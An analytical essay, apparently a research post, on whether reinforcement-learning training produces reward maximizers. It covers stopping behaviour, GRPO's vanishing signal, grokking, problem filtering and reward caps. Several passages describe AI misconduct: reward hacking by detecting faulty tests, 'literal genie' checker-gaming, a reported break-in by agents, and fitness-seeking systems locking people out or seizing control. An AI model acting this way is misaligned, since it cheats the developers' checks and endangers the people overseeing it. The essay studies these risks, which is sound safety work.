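| Policy | Reward with a bar of 70 | Reward with a bar of 90 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops at 80 points | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.41 |
| Reads the bar and stops there | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Always continues to step 300 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When the bar is 90, the second policy passes after 100 steps and earns 0.9. The third also passes after 100 steps, but then loses another 0.2 on steps that gain it nothing. Training would favour the second policy, and raising the bar wouldn't change this as long as both could still reach it.

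A defender of step 4 could object that the third policy is a poor maximizer because it maximizes points rather than reward. A policy that maximized reward would also stop at step 100, since every later step lowers its reward. This objection is correct, so the example counts only against pursuing ever more of whatever the task measures. It doesn't count against aiming at reward, because a reward-maximizer and a planner that just finishes the task behave identically here. They would behave differently if there were another way to get reward, such as altering the program that counts the points.

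A language model can also easily learn to read the bar a task sets. Its tasks are usually written requests that describe what the user wants, and its pretraining text contains many examples of people who finish a job and move on to something else. Training on only one game would put less pressure on a network to develop an aim that changes with the task, but even the Sokoban planner's aim ended with the level.

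### When it pays to continue

The order changes if the score is open-ended. Suppose there is no bar and every point adds 0.01 to the reward, so each step after the first ten adds ten times as much as it subtracts. Continuing to step 300 then earns 2.6, while stopping at 90 points earns 0.8. However, a planner that follows the task would also continue, because the task asks for as many points as possible. If training includes some tasks with a bar and some without, a planner that checks which kind it has will earn more than one that always continues.

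A hidden bar is more favourable to the maximizer. Suppose that the policy can't see the bar, and that the chance of its being higher than *t* points halves with every 50 points, so that it is 2^(−*t*/50). One more point then raises the chance of passing by about

(ln 2 / 50) × 2^(−*t*/50)

and costs 0.001. The two are equal at about 190 points, nearly four times the level that half of all bars lie below. A policy that stops there earns an average of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for continuing to step 300 and 0.58 for stopping at 80 points. The maximizer beats the policy with the fixed cap, as the argument from rising bars predicts, although it is still not the best.

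A smaller penalty per step moves the stopping point further out. If the penalty were only 0.0001 and episodes were long enough, the best policy would continue to about 356 points. With no penalty, there would never be a reason to stop. A planner without information about its grader's requirements can therefore look much like a maximizer, especially when the penalty for extra work is small.

Graders can also reward excess directly. When developers train a language model on human preferences, as Byrnes describes in *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026), a person picks the better of two outputs. The comparison has no fixed passing score. If two attempts both have 90 points, one more point turns a tie into a win, which is worth far more than the penalty for a step. As the policy improves, the attempts it has to beat improve too.

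The argument from rising bars works best in this setting. But the quantity that increases is whatever the judge prefers, which according to Byrnes is often flattery, and it increases within a single answer. A model could learn to make each answer as pleasing as possible without having any goal that extends beyond that answer.

### Limits on amount, time and effort

An aim can be limited in amount, time or effort. The second warehouse robot, which aims for ten boxes and no more, has a limit on amount. An agent that cares only about the present episode has a limit on time, and one that gives up when the work takes too long or too many resources has a limit on effort. Training affects these three kinds of limit quite differently.

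Suppose a policy limits how much of something it tries to produce. If it is rewarded for passing a test, training neither strengthens nor weakens that limit, as long as the limit is at or above the passing mark and extra work doesn't reduce the reward. If the reward instead keeps rising with the amount produced, training weakens any limit that the policy could exceed.

As for *time*, nothing that happens after an episode can affect the reward for that episode. If an agent spends 20 steps storing supplies for a later episode, it loses 0.02 reward in the example above, and training weakens the habit. But an agent that cares about next year and meanwhile does its task well loses no reward. Training therefore discourages sacrificing present reward for the future, but doesn't discourage long-term aims as such. Training on longer tasks also lengthens the period over which planning ahead increases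 reward.

Training affects *effort* most directly, and can raise or lower it. Penalties for long answers reward a policy for stopping early. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that when developers combine such penalties with poor checking, careless work may get the most reward. Difficult tasks reward persistence. If success gives a reward of 1 and each step subtracts 0.001, a policy that succeeds at step 100 gets more reward than one that gives up at step 50. Trying again is worthwhile whenever the next step has more than a one in a thousand chance of success.

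Limiting how much a planner aims to achieve restrains it only if something also limits its effort, because success is rarely certain. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for passing a test and loses 0.001 for each step it takes. Its finished work has a 1 percent chance of failing, and each check takes ten steps and halves that chance. The first check would add 0.005 to the expected reward but incur a penalty of 0.01, so the agent stops. If the penalty per step were a tenth as large, three checks would be worthwhile. With no penalty, another check always raises the expected reward slightly, so the agent keeps checking forever and behaves like a maximizer of its chance of passing, even though its goal is only one pass.

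So a planner with a modest goal can still take extreme actions to be more certain of achieving it. For most tasks, it would gain that certainty through harmless checking. A very capable system might gain it by preventing people from interfering, for example by locking everyone else out of the warehouse where the boxes are kept.

### Reward-seeking within one episode

These distinctions matter for the fitness-seekers described earlier, especially for a system that cares only about high reward in the present episode. Redwood Research considers such systems notably safer than schemers, though it calls its analysis inherently speculative.

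The amount of reward these systems seek is usually capped. If the maximum reward for an episode is 1, developers can provide it while giving up almost nothing, so they could make a deal in which the system gets its reward as long as it appears to behave safely. A system that aimed for the largest possible number in its reward register, and could write to the register, would have no such cap.

A system that cares only about reward in the current episode has little chance to seize control of anything if the episode consists of only a few actions. Separate copies of the system also have no common goal, and one would readily report another's misconduct if this earned it reward. A system that intrinsically wants developers to keep deploying it is less limited, because it cares about more than one episode and is harder to satisfy, but Redwood Research doubts that this goal is clearly ambitious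 enough to motivate taking power from all of humanity.

An agent that cares only about its reward in the current episode has almost no limit on its effort, except where effort itself lowers the reward. It cannot make up for a failure later, so it may take desperate and conspicuous measures when an attempt is going badly. Redwood Research expects developers to notice this behaviour at first, but not necessarily to find it alarming enough to stop. Redwood also fears that, with far more capable systems, taking control by force could become the most reliable way to secure even a modest reward.

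Even if a system has only short-term goals when training ends, one copy might acquire a long-term goal during deployment, by chance or because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task. It could then pass the goal to other copies through shared memory or messages. Training for reward would not have selected this goal, so evidence about the system's motives from the end of training may no longer be accurate a month later.

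### What trained agents aim at

Experiments on trained agents reveal more about what the agents seek than about how much of it they seek. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small networks to walk to an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in eight-by-eight mazes. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and each step that didn't reach it gave a reward of −0.1. Twelve agents learned a single goal. Another 96 learned one goal and then a second, with three million training steps per goal.

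Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some in colours and shapes the agents had never seen, and let each agent make 100 attempts per pair. To test whether its choices were consistent, they gave every object a score for that agent, so that

P(chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

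Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. The agents had never had to choose between these objects in training, so this much consistency is surprising. It fits a planner that ranks outcomes, but it also fits a heuristic that draws the agent more strongly towards some shapes than others.

The scores mostly tracked how conspicuous the features were. Shape generally mattered more than colour, crosses had the strongest influence, and black had the weakest. An agent that has learned to reach a black cross may therefore be looking for crosses of any colour. This is the same problem as the red doors, except that Brown and Young can partly predict which feature the agent will pursue.

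Goals from the first stage also survived the second, even when the second goal had nothing in common with them. This is limited evidence against Ruthenis's premise that training removes every aim except reward, because the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal. The old preference never drew the agent away from that goal, so nothing in training penalized it. The result suggests that leftover aims persist when they are harmless in training, but it doesn't show what happens when they reduce reward.

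If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. After training on a red cross, for example, it would learn less about black from a black cross than it otherwise would. The model that Brown and Young propose makes this easy to understand. It describes an agent by a few hidden variables, and changes them step by step to increase

*J* = *P* + τ*h*(*P*)

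where *P* is the probability of reaching the goal. The function *h* measures how uncertain the outcome is and is largest when *P* is one half, and τ sets how much this counts. *J* is highest when *P* is 1/(1 + e^(−1/τ)), which is about 98 percent for τ = 0.25. An agent that already walks to crosses begins the second stage close to this level, so there is little pressure left to make it care about black.

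None of this tests whether the agent wants only a limited number of crosses, because reaching an object ended the episode in training and counted as the agent's choice in the tests. An agent that wanted one cross would have behaved the same as an agent that wanted every cross. A useful variation would put several crosses in the maze, reward only the first, and let the agent stop whenever it liked. Researchers could then remove the penalty for walking and see whether the agent went on to the other crosses.

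For language models, the evidence is more anecdotal. Byrnes associates reinforcement learning on checkable answers with what he calls "literal genie" misbehaviour, in which a model satisfies the checker without doing what its developers meant. His example in *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, mentioned earlier. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he writes that his impression is that such training makes language models more ruthless where it has an effect, but he acknowledges that he relies on other people's reports about these models. A literal genie may use unacceptable means and still stop once it has granted the wish, so this pattern is stronger evidence that models aim to satisfy the checker than it is for step 4.

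A commenter on the post thought the agents had something closer to an aim without a time limit. In the commenter's view, communicating through a message board had turned their short-term goal of solving their tasks into a long-term goal of breaking into OpenAI to get the solution. But an agent can follow a long plan without having a long-term goal. If it wants only to finish its present task, it may still spend days on a break-in if that looks like the best way to finish. To tell which kind of goal such agents have, investigators would need to know what they do after they have the solution and still have access to the computers they broke into.

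## What changes when the reward is already earned

Most training tasks give an agent no further reward once it has solved them. Step 5 of the claim is that reward keeps distinguishing better policies from worse ones until a maximizer appears. If a policy earns the maximum reward before then, training cannot favour a maximizer by giving it more reward.

The pressure weakens well before that point. If a policy already earns 0.99 out of 1, no rival can beat it by more than 0.01. In the earlier example, the general pattern needed a total push of 4.6 to catch up with the local habit. This takes 23 units of time with a steady advantage of 0.2, but 460 with an advantage of 0.01. A maximizer that first appears when the policy nearly always succeeds would therefore spread very slowly, if at all.

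### Three meanings of "saturation"

Researchers use "saturation" for three conditions. In *reward saturation*, the policy earns nearly all the reward available. With a *vanishing signal*, training on the policy's attempts at a problem doesn't change the policy. With a *flattening curve*, each increase in computation improves performance less than the one before.

The training signal usually vanishes when reward saturates, but it also vanishes when a policy earns no reward. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems. These problems give almost no signal, although all of their reward is still unearned. A training curve can also flatten when a model passes only 60 percent of its tests. A report that training has "saturated" is therefore not evidence that the policy has no reward left to earn.

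### Eight attempts that all pass

The vanishing signal is easiest to see in GRPO, the algorithm mentioned earlier, whose full name is Group Relative Policy Optimization. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. If *Rᵢ* is the reward of attempt *i*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ is the average reward of the group, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

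Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If four pass, each success has an advantage of about 1 and each failure −1. If seven pass, each success has an advantage of 0.38 and the single failure −2.65. If all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports that the number of such problems keeps growing during training.

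A group carries a signal only if it contains at least one success and one failure. If the model passes with probability *p*, the chance of this is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

| Pass rate | Chance that a group of eight carries a signal | Most information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 57% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.99 | 8% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 0.01 bits |

GRPO partly compensates for this by dividing by the standard deviation, which makes a rare failure count for more. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* that the average push is then proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the pass rate. As the pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the push falls to a fifth of its size. Without the division, it would fall to a twenty-fifth.

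Larger groups also help. At a pass rate of 0.99, a group of 64 attempts provides a training signal 47 percent of the time. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the computing budget before levelling off. On easy problems, the extra attempts mainly improved the model's worst results. Training on nearly solved problems can therefore make a policy more reliable, if a developer is willing to generate many redundant successes.

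### How much a pass or a fail can convey

The last column of the table comes from a standard formula, which the essay *bits per sample* applies to reinforcement learning. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits per attempt. The limit is highest when the result is as uncertain as a coin toss, and it approaches zero when anyone could have predicted the result.

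This undermines the assumption in Hubinger and colleagues' bits model that each reward carries about the same number of bits. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts one bit for each of the 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. If that model had passed each problem 99 percent of the time throughout, the rewards could have carried at most about 430,000 bits in total. Developers who keep training on solved tasks therefore add steps but little optimization.

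Counting bits can understate the effect of reinforcement learning, however. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that language models often improve markedly within ten training steps. It suggests that most of the bits in pretraining go to predicting incidental words, while the few bits from reward all concern success at the task. This is a plausible explanation of why so few bits have such large effects. But if a maximizer and a planner that stops when it is done pass equally often, no number of pass-or-fail results can distinguish them.

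### Curves that level off

In the largest published study of how performance grows with reinforcement learning, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of computation on graphics processors. They trained models mostly on mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 similar problems that they had set aside. The pass rate *R* after an amount of computation *C* followed an S-shaped curve,

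*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘᵢ𝒹/*C*)ᴮ)

where *R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches, *C*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. With *B* = 2, for example, a model achieves 90 percent of the gain at three times *C*ₘᵢ𝒹 and 99 percent at about ten times. In their longest run, of 100,000 hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second.

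The ceiling was far below a perfect score. It was 0.61 for one model with 8 billion weights. An earlier version of the training method had levelled off at 0.52 because of small rounding differences between the program that generated the attempts and the one that updated the weights. Larger models and longer reasoning also raised the ceiling, so the flattening of the curve had little to do with the policy having earned all the reward.

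The pressure that remains at an average pass rate of 0.61 also depends on how the passes are spread across problems. If the model passes each problem 61 percent of the time, nearly every group of attempts carries a signal. If it always solves 61 percent of the problems and never the rest, no group does. *LiteResearcher* (2026), which describes a method for training research agents, reports a plateau of the second kind, where the model solved the easy tasks and completely failed the complex ones.

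Later studies differ on how soon the curve flattens. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which every doubling of computation adds the same amount to the score. Both curves fitted the first 200 training steps of the paper's two Qwen runs almost equally well. By step 350, the run on mathematics alone had stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the run that also included programming had begun to flatten. Even the steadier rise must end eventually, because a pass rate can't exceed 1. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar steady relationship for test loss.

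The ceiling may depend largely on training before reinforcement learning. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models that predict text better after pretraining also perform better after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Their ceiling also seemed to be higher, but only the runs with a tiny model of 20 million weights provided enough data to estimate it.

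### What decides between policies that tie

Once training has reached full reward on a set of pass-or-fail tasks, a maximizer, a planner that stops when it is done and a sufficiently good kludge would all get the same score, so training can no longer select between them by reward. Which one it produces then depends on the biases towards simple or fast solutions discussed earlier, and on several other factors.

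The order of learning matters when two approaches earn the same reward, because the more common one usually pushes the other out, as in the earlier example of the formula and planning. For a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out, Cheng and colleagues proved that even a very small penalty for moving away from the original model prevents this. The policy then keeps the original model's relative preferences among the strategies that training favours. In their experiments, they sorted up to 16 solutions to each of 240 questions by main idea, and found that training reduced the average number of distinct approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66.

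*bits per sample* conjectures that the head start of simple heuristics explains why models win programming competitions but leave obvious faults in larger projects. If that is right, then when several behaviors earn the same reward, the trained model will do whatever the pretrained model already tended to do. For most written requests, that probably means finishing the task and stopping.

A length penalty breaks the tie between correct answers of different lengths, and GRPO can amplify even a tiny penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of eight correct answers earn 0.99 after the penalty and four longer ones earn 0.98, the mean is 0.985 and the standard deviation is 0.005. The advantages are then about 1 and −1, the same as if four answers had passed and four had failed. This works against a policy that continues after the task is done, unless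 the developers discard the group because all its answers were correct.

*Weight decay* is another possible tie-breaker. At every update, the training program shrinks all the weights by a small fraction, so weights that do nothing for the reward gradually disappear. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs on an Nvidia model, none of which used weight decay or a penalty for moving away from the original model. When developers do use weight decay, its effect depends on the settings and can be negligible. The fraction removed per update is the learning rate times the decay setting. With the learning rate of one millionth that Cheng and colleagues used and a decay setting of 0.1, a thousand updates would shrink the weights by 0.01 percent.

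### Grokking

A network can still change a great deal after it reaches a perfect score on its training data. In *grokking*, which Power and colleagues described in 2022, a network first memorizes its training examples but fails on new ones. Much later, often suddenly, it begins to answer the new ones correctly.

The standard example is modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Modulo 97, for instance, 50 + 60 is 13. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten training runs at each of eight settings of weight decay:

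| Weight decay | Runs that came to generalize | Average time until they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 10 each | |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 steps |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 steps |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 steps |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 steps |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,700 steps |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | |

The usual explanation is that memorizing every answer takes larger weights than a general rule does, so weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, eventually favours the rule. With weight decay set to 0.1, the paper's measure of weight size fell from about 13,400 when the network had memorized its examples to 1,900 when it had learned to generalize. Too much decay prevents the network from learning properly. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) worked out an exact version for linear models, which are much simpler than neural networks. Some changes to these models'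 weights leave every training prediction the same, and weight decay alone drives those changes. This is the closest mathematical parallel to several policies that all earn full reward.

Researchers disagree about whether weight decay is necessary for grokking. The networks in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) grokked only with weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) attributes much of weight decay's usefulness to preventing rounding errors that would otherwise stop the network from learning. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which delayed generalization occurs without weight decay.

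Grokking is good evidence that a network can keep changing after it reaches a perfect training score. A defender of the claim could use it to argue that a kludge might be replaced by a planner long after both earn full reward, if the planner needs smaller weights. But grokking is only loosely comparable to reinforcement learning. These networks learn by prediction, so one that gives the right answer a probability of 99 percent is still trained towards 99.9 percent even though its score is already perfect, whereas GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt passes.

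Arguing from grokking to a maximizer is even harder. The network replaced memorized answers with a rule that gives the same answers on the training data and correct answers elsewhere, but it didn't start pursuing more of anything. To predict a drift towards maximizing, one would have to show that a maximizer needs smaller weights than a planner that stops. It might, because it doesn't need to check whether the task is finished, but removing that check could take more changes than keeping it. A language model has to recognize the end of a task anyway to submit its answer, and it has learned to do so before reinforcement learning starts.

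### How developers keep reward scarce

The best defense of step 5 is that developers rarely leave a policy at full reward for long. They remove problems it already solves, because training on them wastes computation.

DAPO uses *dynamic sampling*, which discards every problem whose attempts all passed or all failed and draws new ones until the batch is full. This keeps the signal strong but becomes expensive as the model improves. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a developer who keeps sampling one problem until it has produced both a success and a failure needs, on average,

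1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1

attempts. That is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 0.5, about 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

Developers can avoid using compute on easy problems by removing them permanently. Khatri and colleagues drop any problem the model has passed at least 90 percent of the time. This raised the curve's ceiling in a direct comparison, but most single changes to their finished method, including this one, affected its efficiency more than its ceiling. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes starting reinforcement learning only after removing every problem the model always solves, then moving gradually from easier to harder problems.

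The practice continued in 2026. *LiteResearcher* tests each question eight times before every stage of training and keeps it only if between one and seven answers are right. *P1-VL* (2026), about a model for physics olympiad problems, reports a stricter rule, which excludes problems with a pass rate above 70 percent and lowers that limit as training proceeds. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no new training algorithm and credits essentially all of its post-training gains to larger, more varied and more checkable sets of tasks and environments, which DeepSeek generates automatically and adjusts for difficulty.

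Dynamic sampling has had mixed results. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), it contributed more to DAPO's gain in accuracy than any other change, but on hard problems it mainly teaches a model to avoid its observed mistakes and does less to strengthen rare correct answers. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it hindered a model after accuracy peaked at around step 75. The paper suggests that the filter may remove a problem's correct answers and leave only bad ones to compare, but this doesn't match DAPO's description, in which the filter removes whole problems.

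Kim and colleagues instead found a way for a model to keep learning from solved problems. They gave a small reasoning model 128 attempts at each of 7,500 mathematics questions and selected the 2,147 questions that it had failed between one and seven times. For each of these, they took one failed attempt, cut it off partway, and had the model continue from there. They chose the cutoff point so that the model recovered about half the time, because the learning signal is strongest there.

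| Training | Average score on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| Ordinary training on the 2,147 questions | 40.7% |
| Continuing from failed attempts at the same questions | 44.5% |
| Ordinary training on 2,147 new questions of medium difficulty | 44.0% |

The model had almost no reward left to gain on these questions only because it so rarely ran into difficulty on them. Deliberately putting it in difficulty restored the pressure to improve, and repeating the procedure with new failures brought further gains. Kim and colleagues also noticed a small drawback: the trained model was somewhat more likely to abandon a correct line of reasoning.

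All of this is strong evidence that pressure for competence lasts much longer than it would if reward came from a fixed set of tasks. This supports the part of step 5 about time. But longer pressure doesn't help the maximizer if a planner that stops when it is done still earns the same reward on each of the harder tasks.

The filters may have a subtler effect on how much effort a policy puts in. If developers train it only on problems it often fails, its first answer is seldom good enough, and trying again or checking once more is often worthwhile. The policy might stay just as persistent on easy tasks, and training would not correct this because the developers have removed those tasks.

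### Scores without a ceiling

Step 5 is most convincing for tasks with an open-ended score, such as making a program run as fast as possible. Under GRPO, the training signal on such a task doesn't weaken as scores rise, and it disappears only when all the attempts get the same score. Eight attempts with scores from 101 to 108 have the same advantages as eight attempts with scores from 1 to 8, because the algorithm subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation.

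*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) describes an idealized "insatiable" choice problem whose reward has no maximum. It proves that each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) of information about a hidden quantity. An agent that learns more can always earn more, so reward continues to distinguish better agents from worse ones. However, the agent in this problem doesn't need to plan, and real tasks have physical limits. For example, a program's running time can't fall below zero.

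When a task's score is open-ended, training still favours a higher score within that task. A planner that follows its instructions will keep going, as a maximizer would, when told to get as much as possible, so open-ended scores alone don't favour the maximizer.

### Capping rewards on purpose

A developer worried about maximizers could cap open-ended scores. Suppose four versions of a program run 2, 3, 5 and 8 times as fast as the original, and the developer gives no extra reward beyond a factor of 3. The last three versions then tie, and once every attempt is at least 3 times as fast, training stops pushing for more speed. Scaling down all the rewards would achieve nothing under GRPO, because halving them also halves the standard deviation and leaves the advantages the same.

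A policy trained with capped reward can still have an unlimited aim. If a warehouse robot's reward stops rising after ten boxes, training has one less reason to produce a robot that tries to collect as many boxes as possible, but it doesn't favour one that tries to collect only ten. Researchers could test the effect of a cap by training two copies of a model, one with capped reward and one without, and then giving both the chance to collect more than a task requires.

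How much capability a cap would sacrifice depends on the task. If a task has a natural standard for success, the cap is already in place, and developers can keep adding harder problems. On nearly solved questions, stopping training would have left the model of Kim and colleagues only 0.1 percentage points behind ordinary training, but 3.9 points behind their better method. If customers want the score itself, as with a program's speed, a cap gives up the improvement they would pay for.

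### Reward that only a faulty grader offers

Caps may be more useful against mistakes in grading. Suppose a programming task has twenty tests, one of which wrongly rejects correct programs, and the model must pass all of them. An honest solution earns 0, while a program that detects the faulty test and returns the answer it accepts earns 1. A model that writes the honest solution has solved the real task, but only a policy that attends to the grader can get the remaining reward.

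Removing solved problems can increase the share of faulty ones in the training set. Imagine 1,000 tasks, of which 20, or 2 percent, have faulty tests that honest solutions pass only some of the time. Once the model can reliably solve 95 percent of the other 980, a filter removes those and leaves 49 sound tasks and the 20 faulty ones, which now make up 29 percent of the set. The filter removes the faulty tasks only when the model has learned to pass their tests reliably. Developers do look for bad tasks, but mostly among those that no attempt passes. P1-VL examines such problems for malformed questions, and LiteResearcher discards them as impossible or too noisy. A task that the model passes half the time looks like ideal training material, whether the task is actually difficult or its test is broken.

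Once a policy solves the real tasks, the remaining training pressure may therefore favour reward-seeking more than maximizing. The policy can still earn at most a reward of 1 from the faulty test, so it has to aim at satisfying the grader but gains nothing by aiming for more than a pass.

If the developer gave full reward for passing nineteen of the twenty tests, the honest program and the cheating one would tie, and training would no longer favour cheating on that task. But a program with one real bug would also earn full reward. The developer has to decide whether faulty tests or careless programs are the bigger problem, which requires knowing roughly how many tests are wrong.
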